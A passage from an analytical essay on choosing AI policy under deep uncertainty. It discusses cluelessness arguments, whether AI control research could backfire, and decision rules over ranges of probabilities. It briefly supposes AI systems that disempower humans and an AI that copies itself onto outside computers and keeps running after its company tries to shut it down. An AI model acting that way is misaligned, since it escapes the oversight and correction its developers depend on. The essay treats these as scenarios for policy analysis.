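The argument also depends on how many options there are. With only the nets and the wishes to choose from, E-admissibility would give the same result. But if a member of the credal set ranks the nets below the wishes because it assigns a high probability to harmful population growth, it would presumably rank paying for family planning above the wishes. If some option is better than the wishes on every member of the credal set, even if it is a different option each time, E-admissibility excludes the wishes. Mogensen isn't sure that such options exist, because many programmes that sounded sensible have achieved nothing or done harm.

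Mogensen doubts that work on AI risk would escape the problem. People who try to improve the long-run future cannot observe whether they have succeeded, so they have to rely on intuitions, which have a poor record where they can be checked. He says he is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but does not know how to defend them. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a 2024 forum post, criticises him for leaving that inclination unexplained. It also argues that he understates the uncertainty by omitting considerations nobody has thought of yet.

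### Effects that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes for the effective altruism movement, has built an argument on those missing considerations. He calls the problem unawareness. People can describe many possible futures only in vague terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over", and some futures have never occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises:

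1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone affected, you need grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is vague enough, you have no such grounds.
3. Your understanding of any two actions is in fact that vague.

So nobody is justified in preferring any action on these grounds. DiGiovanni thinks other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion, still apply.

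His main example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if their goals conflict with ours. An earlier post, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), sorts the future into four kinds: rule by AI systems that have disempowered humans, rule by relatively benevolent humans, rule by relatively malevolent humans, and everything else. It multiplies the value of each kind by how much the research changes its probability, then adds up the results.

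In one pair of estimates, the research lowers the chance of AI rule by 2 percentage points. One of these points goes to benevolent humans, 0.9 to the "everything else" category and 0.1 to malevolent humans. AI rule is worth 0.7, malevolent rule −0.2, and everything else 0. If benevolent rule is worth 2, the total is

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058.

If benevolent rule is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122, and the research does harm even though it makes an AI takeover less likely. In another pair of cases, the research lowers the chance of AI rule by 0.2 points. It does good if all of that probability shifts to benevolent rule, and harm if four-fifths of it shifts to other outcomes, which could include a war with new weapons of mass destruction.

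DiGiovanni says that these figures are made up, and that this is the point, because nothing in the evidence would justify narrower ranges. But a calculation whose inputs allow both positive and negative effects will naturally give a range that includes both, so what matters is whether the evidence rules out some of the inputs. He quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable credal set contains a distribution on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate the potential for such efforts to backfire. The dispute is about whether the work does good or harm, because if the only question were how much good it does, even a very wide range would leave it worth doing.

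The test from the start of this section can be applied to DiGiovanni's range for the effect of control research on the probability of AI rule, which runs from a cut of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1 point. If only the two ends were possible, the research would lower the risk on average as long as the chance of the bad end was below two-thirds. So someone who suspends judgment has to consider it reasonable to think that control research is twice as likely to raise the chance of a takeover as to lower it. DiGiovanni describes ways this could happen but gives no evidence that they are likely.

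DiGiovanni extends the argument to people who try to avoid the problem by building capacity to act later, for example by saving money or doing more research. Their better-informed future selves might do much good. But if one person's saving leads others to save, they may miss urgent opportunities, and research may draw attention to the wrong plans. These side effects seem less troubling than the ones in his control example, because saving money affects so little else. He also points out that an action can be better than doing nothing without being better than what you would have done anyway. Suppose you can't compare your current choice with doing nothing, and more thinking would only lead you to another action that you can't compare with your current choice. Then you have no impartial reason to think more.

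### Replies to the unawareness argument

The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, invited people to refute DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the entries it published that August. The judges gave several prizes but withheld the largest, and said that nothing had changed their minds much. They included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, who were judging criticism of their own work, so the verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

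Critics of the first premise say that people have to choose something, so no two actions can be impossible to compare. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose does not give a reason to choose one over the other. This seems right, since a person can pick between two unknown doors without believing that either is better. Others would rather rely on simple rules of thumb than on estimates of expected value. He replies that a rule of thumb is a reason to act only if there is some reason to think following it leads to better results.

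Another reply to the first premise is that some actions are obviously better than others, so one of the premises must be false even if nobody can say which. Mogensen is sympathetic to this reply. DiGiovanni objects that nobody directly perceives that an action has the best total consequences, and that intuitions about such a complicated sum deserve little trust. This objection is stronger for the distant future than for an AI law, because a legislature mostly cares about effects on the people it represents.

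The dispute over the second premise is largely about whether a person should act on a best guess, which the next section covers. A prize-winning reply accepts the credal set and uses the result about lotteries from the previous section. If some lottery beats an action on every member of the set, people are justified in preferring the lottery, so the claim that no preference is ever justified is false. One judge replied that being best on a single member gives an action little support. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one member and terrible on another, where campaigning for a pause is better.

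Critics of the third premise argue that the effects nobody has thought of cancel out, because there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. DiGiovanni replies that each newly discovered effect gives a reason to expect more of the same kind. For example, someone who supports better treatment for AI systems that might be conscious may learn that this could help hostile AI systems win people's sympathy. They then have some reason to expect the remaining effects to be bad on balance, but no way of saying by how much. This is a good reply for anyone who has just found a serious objection, but it doesn't show that the undiscovered bad effects greatly outweigh the good ones.

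Everyday choices also have consequences that nobody foresees, but DiGiovanni accepts that people aren't clueless about whether to wear a seat belt. He says cluelessness arises when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. For everyday goals, people understand the causes fairly well or have often succeeded before. He thinks neither is true of the far future. An AI incident scheme falls somewhere in between. Nobody has run one for systems that can escape control, but other industries collect reports of accidents, and people broadly understand how such schemes work.

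*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. West argues that this model makes it possible to estimate how much unawareness remains and to set a bound on it. The model fits some policy failures, such as a loophole that anyone could have found by reading a bill more carefully. It fits less well when nobody could have worked out the missing fact, such as how a rival government will react.

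### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key parts of his argument, has suggested a way to act despite it. If you can tell that one option is better in some respects and have no idea how the options compare in the others, you have a reason to choose it and no reason against it. This approach, known as bracketing, treats the other effects as giving no guidance, rather than assuming that they cancel out. Someone deciding between the nets and the wishes would choose the nets, because they save lives now.

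Bracketing needs a principle for choosing how to divide up the effects, because different divisions can lead to different choices. A donor might say that she can tell the nets save lives and is clueless about everything else, so she should choose the nets. But she could also pick out a possible future in which huge numbers of people live happily, say that the nets make that future less likely, and say she is clueless about the rest. Then she should choose the wishes.

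Defenders of one version ask how each option affects each person, leave out the people for whom the answer is unclear, and compare the results for everyone else. They divide the effects by person because people are the ones who benefit or suffer. But this may leave little to compare, since the nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others. DiGiovanni also has doubts because the bracketed effects still matter to him, even if he can't judge them.

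A legislature can reasonably leave more out of its analysis than a philanthropist who counts everyone who may ever live. Shulman and Thornley already do so by counting only people alive today. A government that follows them need not ask whether a future run by AI might be better for the universe than one run by humans, the question that turned DiGiovanni's first estimate from good to harm. Its mandate to protect its citizens gives it a reason to limit whom it counts. But it would still have to consider whether a policy raises the risk to those citizens over the next few decades, because that doubt remains no matter whom it counts.

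### Ways an AI policy could backfire

The best-known warning about a pause in AI development is that it might stop only the careful developers. If some of the competing countries refused to join, a pause could give them the lead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if careful developers are the first to build extremely powerful AI and 70% if careless ones are. If the careful ones have a 75% chance of being first, the overall risk is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70%, or 40%. At that risk, the long pause on the example menu is worth 140 units after subtracting its cost of 180. But if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones will be first and the risk will rise to 70%. The pause will then be worth −480 units, a loss of 300 from the added risk plus the cost of 180. A 22.6% chance of this outcome makes the pause no better than doing nothing. Standards are also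 worth 140 units at a 40% risk, so any chance of this outcome makes them the better choice, provided they don't drive development elsewhere too.

The argument depends on how close the careless developers are to the careful ones and how much they rely on them. If they mainly copy published methods or the leaders' models, stopping the leaders would slow them down too. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a few governments could limit the supply to countries that didn't join a pause. But a rival that already has enough chips could carry on, and a pause would give other countries a stronger motive to make their own chips. No country has imposed a pause lasting years on AI training, so there is no direct evidence about which effect would be larger. A legislator who supports a national pause should be able to say why she thinks the chance of driving development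 elsewhere is below the limit.

People who fund AI safety research face a related worry that it makes AI more capable as well as safer. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which drew a lot of money into the industry. Defenders can argue that companies would soon have found something similar, and that models trained this way refuse many dangerous requests. Both sides are partly guessing, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the method.

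DiGiovanni mentions another way that research on AI control might backfire. If companies believe they can contain dangerous systems, they may become complacent and build them sooner. This would happen only if companies now hold back out of fear and would trust the new methods too much. Researchers may also find that systems are harder to contain than companies thought, which would make companies more cautious. A regulator could look for evidence in how companies' release decisions change after they adopt control methods, but DiGiovanni reports none.

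A cheap policy can also do harm by taking the place of a better one. Suppose the legislature might adopt safety standards next year if it does nothing this year, but passing a reporting law would make its members feel they had dealt with the problem. If p is 90%, standards are worth 340 units and reporting 89.95, so reporting would be worse than doing nothing if it lowered the chance of getting standards by more than 26.5 percentage points. If p is 10%, the threshold is just under 50 points. If p is below 5%, standards have negative value, so blocking them would be a benefit. But incident reports might equally build support for standards by showing how often things go wrong.

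Legislators can sometimes change a policy so that a particular kind of harm cannot happen. For example, a pause could take effect only once the main rival countries have signed up. With the figures above and a risk of 40%, this pause would be worth 140 units if they signed and nothing if they didn't, so it would be no worse than doing nothing in either case. A country could still sign and then cheat, and the condition doesn't protect against that unless the other countries can check what happens in its data centres.

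## Choosing one policy from those that remain

Maximality leaves the legislature with four policies: incident reporting, safety standards, the partial slowdown and the long pause. E-admissibility removes the slowdown, but the legislature can adopt only one of the other three. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed many ways to make this choice, and each of the four policies is best under at least one of them.

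The table gives the figures that the main proposals use. The expected loss includes a policy's cost. A policy's regret at a given probability is how far its expected value falls short of that of the best policy at that probability.

| Policy | Expected net benefit at p = 3% | At 13% | At 45% | Highest expected loss in the range | Largest regret in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2.95 | 12.95 | 44.95 | 810.05 | 450.05 |
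| Safety standards | −8 | 32 | 160 | 560 | 200 |
| Partial slowdown | −73.2 | −17.2 | 162 | 486 | 126 |
| Long pause | −156 | −76 | 180 | 360 | 179.25 |

### Replacing the range with an average

The simplest way to choose is to average the range into one probability and pick the policy with the highest expected value, but there are several ways to average 0.1% and 90%. Their geometric mean, the square root of 0.001 × 0.9, is 3%, where reporting is the best policy. A belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale has a mean of about 13%, where standards are best. The midpoint is 45%, where the pause is best.

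The geometric mean is hard to defend here. Each policy's expected value is a linear function of p, so somebody who is unsure about p should use the ordinary mean, weighting each probability by how plausible they find it. Suppose a legislator thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 50%. Standards lose about 20 units at 0.01% and gain 180 at 50%, so they gain 80 on average, while reporting gains about 25. Yet the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.7%, which would lead the legislator to choose reporting. The geometric mean also depends on whether the question is about the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe ranges from 10% to 99.9%, and its geometric mean is 32%. That leaves a 68% chance of catastrophe, which would lead to choosing the pause.

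This matters for interpreting one estimate of AI risk that is much lower than most surveys give. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six steps to catastrophe, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence. One step was that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates instead picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%.

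The simulated risks were lopsided, with about half below 3% and around 5% at 50% or more. A single low answer can make the product small. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and further answers can't raise the product because none can exceed 100%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and considers the distribution of risks more important than the figure of 1.6%.

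But the ordinary mean of the products should stay close to 18.7%, because the simulation draws the answer to each step separately. The fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean, which would change the choice on the example menu from standards to reporting. Bates acknowledges that the simple mean and the median are both higher than 1.6%, and that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

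Drawing the answers separately also leaves out any tendency for people who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others, and such a tendency would raise the mean. When respondents estimated the overall probability directly, their average answer was 23.2%. As Bates says, the result also depends on treating catastrophe as a series of steps that must all happen. If humanity instead had to survive several separate dangers, the same kind of simulation would make survival look unlikely.

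Even if it uses the ordinary mean, the legislature has to choose weights. Suppose it puts all the weight on the two ends of the range. Reporting is best if the 90% end gets less than 7.3% of the weight, the pause is best if it gets more than 44.4%, and standards are best in between. Deciding which of these intervals the weight falls in is easier than finding the exact value of p, but evidence that leaves the range so wide may not be enough to do that either.

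When there are several models, an analyst can weight them by their past performance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends averaging models this way, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do, and notes that this has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts. But weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), researchers have been unable to rank climate models unambiguously or identify a best one, even with the historical climate record. The paper describes a proposal by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio to use several credible models side by side instead of a single projection. Models of AI catastrophe have no record of success or failure, so their weights would be the analyst's own opinion. Comparing them could still be useful because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points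 out, disagreement between models shows which assumptions matter most.

Another rule is to count each probability in the credal set as a vote for the policy that is best at that probability. Bradley considers this idea in his doctoral thesis, *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, and finds that the result depends on how one measures the share of the set that favours an option. If the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 62% of the votes go to reporting. If they are spread evenly on the ordinary scale, about 56% go to the pause. Voting also ignores how much better one policy is than another at each probability. With the logarithmic distribution, reporting wins the vote although standards have the higher average value.

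### One fragile credence or many credences

Some people think the legislature should never have adopted a range. Lewis argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that a person should have a single credence about each question and also keep track of how fragile it is, meaning how much it might change with more thought or evidence. For example, a credence about how a coin will land is more fragile when the coin is untested than after a hundred tosses.

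On this view, fragility affects how long you should think before you act, and your best guess determines what you do. Lewis would act on his best guess whether he had only a few minutes to think or had spent a thousand years on the question and was still very uncertain. It is a mistake to settle for a few minutes' thought when a lot depends on the guess and more thought would probably improve it.

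Lewis has two main complaints about credal sets. The first is that a single member can prevent one option from ranking above another. On the example menu, standards are better than reporting at every probability above 6.65%, but the members below that level leave the question open. He thinks people nearly always have some sense that certain members are more reasonable than others, even if they can't state it precisely, and that it is better to build this into a distribution than to discard it. The second complaint is that nobody can tell exactly which distributions belong in their set, and one set may rule out an option that another, equally reasonable-looking set allows.

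Lewis also cites evidence from forecasting. In December 2017, a forecasting website asked whether any EU country other than Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew little about politics in most of the 27 countries, but he answered 10%, and none of them scheduled one. In his version of the Brier score, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. His forecasts averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone whose range included probabilities above 50% could not have said that an even-money bet against a referendum was better than no bet. Lewis compares such a person to a poker player who folds too often.

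DiGiovanni, who defends imprecise credences, replies that a person with a range who must name a number needn't pick one at random, so the fact that precise forecasts beat random ones is no objection to ranges. He allows that precision may help forecasters in geopolitics, but says nobody has shown that their skill extends to the distant future. He also thinks Lewis's proposal doesn't solve the problem, because evidence that can't settle the probability usually can't settle how to weight the candidate probabilities either. Any rule for equal weights gives different answers depending on where you apply it. In the earlier three-step argument, for example, taking the midpoint of each step gives about a 15% probability of catastrophe, while the midpoint of the final range is about 45%. On the example menu, the lower probability favors standards and the higher one favors the pause.

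The forecasting record supports Lewis only on the point that quick guesses about unfamiliar subjects can be informative. But he says that his 10% came mostly from base rates, and there are none for AI catastrophe. He replies that forecasters often have to go beyond base rates, for instance when they judge how much a rumour raises the chance that an official will lose his job. They do, but they eventually learn how those judgements turned out. Nobody has had such feedback about AI catastrophe, so nobody knows whether the same habits of judgement work there.

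There are also reasons besides forecasting to use ordinary expected value. A person with one credence can rank every option, and the order does not change if other options are added or removed, or if they face an added loss that is the same whichever option they choose. Most of the rules below give up at least one of these properties. The philosopher Adam Elga has also argued that people with credal sets can make foolish sequences of choices, which a later section on decisions over time covers.

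The two sides differ less in practice than in theory, because averaging over the range always selects an E-admissible policy. A legislator with a credal set can therefore choose by averaging without breaking her own rules. Unlike Lewis, she need not believe the average, and she can accept that colleagues who chose other weights were equally reasonable.

### Avoiding the worst expected outcome

Γ-maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. Here that option is the pause, whose expected loss, including its cost, is never more than 360 units. The expected loss can reach 486 units for the slowdown, 560 for standards, and 810 for reporting.

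All four policies do worst at 90%, so a legislature following the rule would act as if it were certain that p was 90%. The low end of the range has no influence. If the range were 0.1% to 12%, for example, the rule would select standards, and it would still do so if the bottom were 1% or 5%. But if p is 0.1%, the pause leaves the legislature 179.2 units worse off than doing nothing would.

The best-known support for this kind of caution comes from a choice Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single credence explains both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

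Γ-maximin explains both choices, in which people prefer the bet whose odds they know. Suppose the prize is £90 and the credal set includes every possible mix of black and yellow. The bet on red is worth £30 in expectation, while the bet on black could be worth nothing. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth £60, while the bet on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as £30.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if they used Γ-maximin with some set of probabilities. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much, because mixing can hedge against the unknown odds. The theorem shows that this sort of caution can be consistent, but not that a legislature ought to adopt it. The theorem's set is also the one that fits the person's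 choices, which may be narrower or wider than the set their evidence allows.

Bradley objects that Γ-maximin can change its recommendation for a reason irrelevant to the choice. Suppose an event could have any probability from 0 to 1. One ticket pays £10 if it happens and nothing otherwise, and another pays £2 if it happens and £8 otherwise. Their lowest expected values are £0 and £2, so the rule picks the second ticket. Now suppose the ticket counts only if a fair coin lands tails. On heads, whichever ticket you hold, you get £6 if the event does not happen and nothing otherwise. The first ticket now has an expected value between £3 and £5 and the second between £1 and £7, so the rule picks the first.

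Γ-maximin also depends on the baseline, as interval dominance does. If analysts measure the policies on the example menu by their net benefit compared with doing nothing, only reporting has a lowest value above zero, so the rule selects reporting instead of the pause. A supporter of the rule can reply that total losses are the right measure because the aim is to limit how badly things go. But the choice between the cheapest policy and the most expensive one can depend on the baseline, which is a serious weakness.

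Γ-maximin can also be cautious about the wrong thing. The earlier example offered a choice between a pound if the next toss of an untested coin lands heads, and a penny for certain plus a pound if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet is worth nothing if the coin always lands tails, while the second is always worth at least a penny. Γ-maximin therefore picks the second, even though the first is far better for almost any plausible coin.

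Levi's version applies E-admissibility first and then uses the worst case to break ties. This does not help with the coin, because the bet on ten heads is E-admissible. On the example menu, his version also selects the pause. Bradley points out that adding an option can make the rule switch between two existing ones. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if an event of unknown probability happens and nothing otherwise. Another pays £4 if it happens and £3 otherwise. Levi's version picks the second ticket, which is always worth at least £3. Now add a third ticket that loses £1 if the event happens and pays £9 otherwise. The second ticket is no longer best at any probability, so the rule switches to the first.

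The pause's advantage on the example menu also depends on the assumption that it always removes 80% of the loss. If the credal set included a distribution on which p was 90% and the pause removed less than 66% of the loss, the pause's worst case would exceed 486 units. The slowdown would then be the more cautious choice, provided its own effect was not in doubt. A legislature worried that a pause might drive development abroad could therefore use Γ-maximin to argue against one.

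### Keeping the largest regret small

Minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Standards would fall 200 units short if p were 90%, and the pause would fall 179 short if p were 0.1%. The slowdown would fall 89 short at 0.1% and 126 short at 90%. Its largest regret is therefore 126, lower than that of standards or the pause, so the rule selects the slowdown.

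The rule appeals to a legislature that wants to avoid a very large mistake in either direction. Unlike Γ-maximin, it also gives the same answer whether analysts use total losses or net benefits, because regret depends only on differences between policies at the same p. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio want climate forecasters to keep several models, and they propose this rule for choosing climate policy without assigning weights to the models.

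But the rule selects a policy that E-admissibility excludes. The legislature could also reduce its largest regret to about 100 by tossing a fair coin between standards and the pause.

Bradley gives an example in which regret seems to lead to the right choice and E-admissibility does not. A coin of unknown bias will be tossed twice, and you can bet that the first toss will be heads, that it will be tails, that the two tosses will match, or that they will differ. Each winning bet pays a pound, but betting on a match costs a penny and betting on a difference earns one. If the chance of heads is 75%, the bet on heads is worth 75 pence and the bet on a match 61.5 pence. The bet on a match is never worth more than 13.5 pence less than the best bet, while each of the other bets can fall much further short. Yet the bet on a match is not the best for any bias, so E-admissibility excludes it.

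This result depends on a gap in the credal set, which includes every bias but no distribution that spreads probability over several biases. Someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails would value the bet on a match at 99 pence and the bets on heads and on tails at 50 pence each. Adding that distribution to the set makes the bet on a match E-admissible. The range of 0.1% to 90% has no such gap, so this example doesn't support choosing the slowdown.

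A bigger problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change the result even if nobody chooses that option. If the legislature could not adopt the pause, the largest regret would be 74 units for standards and 89 for the slowdown, so the rule would select standards. Adding the pause raises the largest regret for standards to 200, and the rule selects the slowdown instead. A member who preferred the slowdown to standards could therefore get it adopted by proposing a pause she did not want.

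Comparing policies two at a time, a method Bradley examines, prevents this kind of switch on the example menu. The pause beats standards because it could be better by as much as 200 units but worse by at most 160. It also beats the slowdown and reporting, so it wins overall. The method always gives a consistent order when every option's value is a linear function of one probability, as here. With more complicated options, the order can be circular. Suppose that under three distributions the first option is worth 10, 1 and 1, the second 1, 9 and 2, and the third 8, 1 and 4. Then the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

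The choice of the slowdown also depends on the top of the range. If the top were 60% instead of 90%, the largest regret would be 80 units for standards, 89 for the slowdown and 179 for the pause, so minimax regret would select standards. The choice switches to the slowdown when the top is about 62%, so a legislature that uses this rule to choose the slowdown has to defend including probabilities above that level.

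### Using a wider range when more is at stake

The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed a way to use judgements that some probabilities are more plausible than others without assigning them weights. A person sorts the probabilities in a credal set into nested groups, from the few they find most plausible to all those they cannot rule out. The higher the stakes of a decision, the larger the group they should use. You might bet a pound on a guess about tomorrow's weather, but before taking a small boat out to sea you would want the trip to look safe under more pessimistic forecasts too.

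Suppose the legislature considers 8% to 20% the most plausible range, is fairly confident that the probability lies between 1% and 35%, and is unwilling to rule out anything from 0.1% to 90%. Over the narrowest range, standards are better than every other policy at every probability, so maximality selects them. Over the middle range, maximality permits reporting and standards. Over the widest, it permits four policies again. A legislature that wanted to choose cautiously among those four could apply Γ-maximin over the same range and adopt the pause.

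The philosophers Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley (not the author of the thesis above) and Roman Frigg have applied this approach to hurricane insurance. Insurers use models of how often hurricanes will strike a coast, and the models give different answers. When little money is at risk, an insurer can rely on the models it trusts most instead of averaging them all. When an error could be ruinous, it can check its prices against a larger group of models. The insurer doesn't have to give each model a precise weight, but it still needs grounds, such as evidence from past hurricanes, to trust some models more than others.

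Data can sometimes determine the groups directly. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* does this for predictions by neural networks. Its method includes a probability distribution in the set if it explains similar past cases nearly as well as the best-fitting one, with a cut-off for how close it must come. With the strictest cut-off, only the best-fitting distribution remains and Γ-maximin gives the same result as ordinary expected value, while with the loosest, every distribution is allowed and the rule guards against the worst possible outcome. In tests on image recognition and other tasks, the method avoided catastrophic errors and lost little in average performance. But it needs past cases that resemble the new one. Without such cases for AI catastrophe, the legislature would have to sort the probabilities by judgement.

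Hill's idea is hard to apply to AI mainly because a decision about human extinction has stakes as high as any, so it calls for the widest range. That leaves the legislature with the same four policies it started with. Treating the cheaper policies as low-stakes decisions, and demanding more confidence only for the pause, which costs 180 units, would ignore what the legislature could lose by rejecting the pause. If p is 90%, choosing reporting instead gives up 450 units. Stakes that depended only on a policy's cost would therefore make the rule favour inaction.

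Hill's idea is more useful for the smaller decisions that come before the large one, such as how much to pay for a study of safety standards. A legislature can reasonably use its most plausible range for these, since a mistake would do little harm.

### Saying how much better one policy is

Under maximality, either one option is better than another or the comparison is left open, and a tiny change in the range of probabilities can switch between these results. For instance, if the bottom of the range falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, reporting no longer counts as better than doing nothing, even though it would lose at most 0.01 units and could still gain 89.95. Some critics would prefer a comparison that comes in degrees.

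One simple measure is the sum of an option's highest and lowest net benefits across the credal set, divided by the difference between them. It is 1 if the lowest is zero, −1 if the highest is zero, and 0 if the largest possible gain and loss are equal. An option that is always better than doing nothing is also given 1. On the example menu, reporting scores 1, standards 0.89, the slowdown 0.64 and the pause 0.50. If the range of probabilities started at 0.04%, reporting's score would fall only to 0.9998.

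These scores measure how one-sided the comparison with doing nothing is, not how much good a policy would do. An option that gains between 1 and 2 units would score higher than one that might lose 1 unit and might gain a billion. To choose among the policies, a graded rule can instead compare the midpoints of their ranges of expected loss. The midpoints are about 270 units for the pause, 288 for the slowdown, 290 for standards and 406 for reporting, so the pause ranks first. The strength of a preference is the gap between two midpoints divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the pause over standards, it is 20/360, or about 0.06 on a scale that runs up to 1.

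This preference is too weak for the legislature to treat the pause as a clear winner. Lowering the top of the range from 90% to 79% would put standards ahead. If the ends of the range are only approximate, a score of 0.06 is hardly different from 0.

Supporters of the midpoint say that it favours neither optimists nor pessimists. It also minimises the largest possible error. But it ignores how the values between the ends are distributed, and it depends on the scale as much as other averages do. The midpoint between 0.1% and 90% is about 45% on a linear scale but 3% on a logarithmic one.

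The rule also violates independence, the principle that adding the same consequences to two options should not reverse the preference between them. Suppose a credal set has three members. Option A is worth 3 under the first and 0 under the other two, while option B is worth 1 under all of them. The midpoints are 1.5 and 1, so A ranks higher. Now suppose something unrelated will cause a loss of 3 under the first two members, whichever option you choose. A's values become 0, −3 and 0, with a midpoint of −1.5. B's values become −2, −2 and 1, with a midpoint of −0.5, so B now ranks higher.

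Defenders of graded rules can reply that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no verdict, and that people may care about the full range of outcomes they face, including the parts they don't control. Neither reply will reassure a legislature whose analysts disagree about how much of the rest of the world to include. The objection does not rule out all graded rules, because a graded rule need not use the midpoint. But it would be safer to use the scores to show where a comparison is close than to let a small difference in midpoints decide.

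### Reasons other than expected outcomes

Bradley thinks that rationality may only be able to rule out options when uncertainty is this severe. People still have to choose, so he allows them to use other rules as tie-breakers, as long as they don't claim that reason requires the result. He calls such a choice arational, which is different from irrational.

He also suggests that it might count in favour of an option if most tie-breakers select it. The pause wins under the ordinary midpoint, Γ-maximin, Levi's version of Γ-maximin, pairwise regret and the graded rule. But on this menu these five rules amount to only two tests, so their agreement supports the pause less than five separate tests would. The midpoint, pairwise regret and the graded rule all amount to choosing the best policy at a probability of 45%, and both versions of Γ-maximin amount to choosing the best policy at 90%.

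DiGiovanni argues that when expected outcomes leave several actions open, a person can turn to other moral reasons, such as a duty to deal with serious wrongs that are already happening, instead of inventing weights. Legislatures have many such reasons. Without having an opinion about p, a legislator can object that a policy treats small companies unfairly, gives a regulator powers it could abuse, or breaks a promise to an ally.

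Public justification may be the most important such reason for a government. Given the costs and effects on the menu, nobody whose estimate lies between 0.1% and 90% can object that reporting does more harm than good. People who put the risk below 5% can make that objection to standards, and people who put it below 22.5% can make it to the pause. A legislature that wants to act only on reasons all these people could accept will therefore adopt reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position, although they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

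But a citizen who puts the risk at 90% can also ask for a justification. By her estimate, reporting would leave her with an expected loss of 810 units, compared with 360 under the pause, and she did not agree to bear that risk. Whether her complaint counts as much as that of a company forced to stop work depends on whether a government owes people protection as well as freedom, and most governments accept that they owe both. A legislature could compare how serious each side's strongest complaint is, but that would bring it back to minimax regret, which favors the slowdown.

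Another way to choose is to compare who bears the burden of each policy. Standards mostly burden the companies that create the risk. A pause also harms patients who would have benefited from new medicines and did nothing to create the danger. A legislature that had narrowed its choice to standards and the pause could reasonably choose standards for this reason. It should say so openly, because a citizen who cares more about protection than about who bears the burden could reject that reason without making any mistake about probability.

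## Revising the range when new evidence arrives

Incidents, safety tests and years without incidents all give a legislature reasons to revise its view of the risk of catastrophe. Someone with a single credence would revise it by Bayes' rule, and someone with a credal set can apply the rule to each member separately to get the new set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats updating each member as the standard procedure. Any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero drops out, because Bayes' rule cannot revise it.

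The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It is above 1 if the evidence favours catastrophe and below 1 if it favours safety. As on the example menu, "catastrophe" here means a catastrophe that would happen if the legislature did nothing.

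### Why a wide range stays wide

Suppose an AI system copies itself onto computers outside the company that built it and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down. Under every member of the credal set, such an incident has a 50% chance of happening this year if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if not, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and the incident multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10. The bottom of the range rises from 0.1% (odds of 1:999) to about 1% (10:999), and the top rises from 90% (9:1) to about 98.9% (90:1).

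The alarming evidence has moved the legislature's range from 0.1%–90% to about 1%–99%, which is 8 percentage points wider. The odds at the top are still about 9,000 times the odds at the bottom, because the rule multiplied both by 10. Evidence that all members interpret the same way can never change that ratio.

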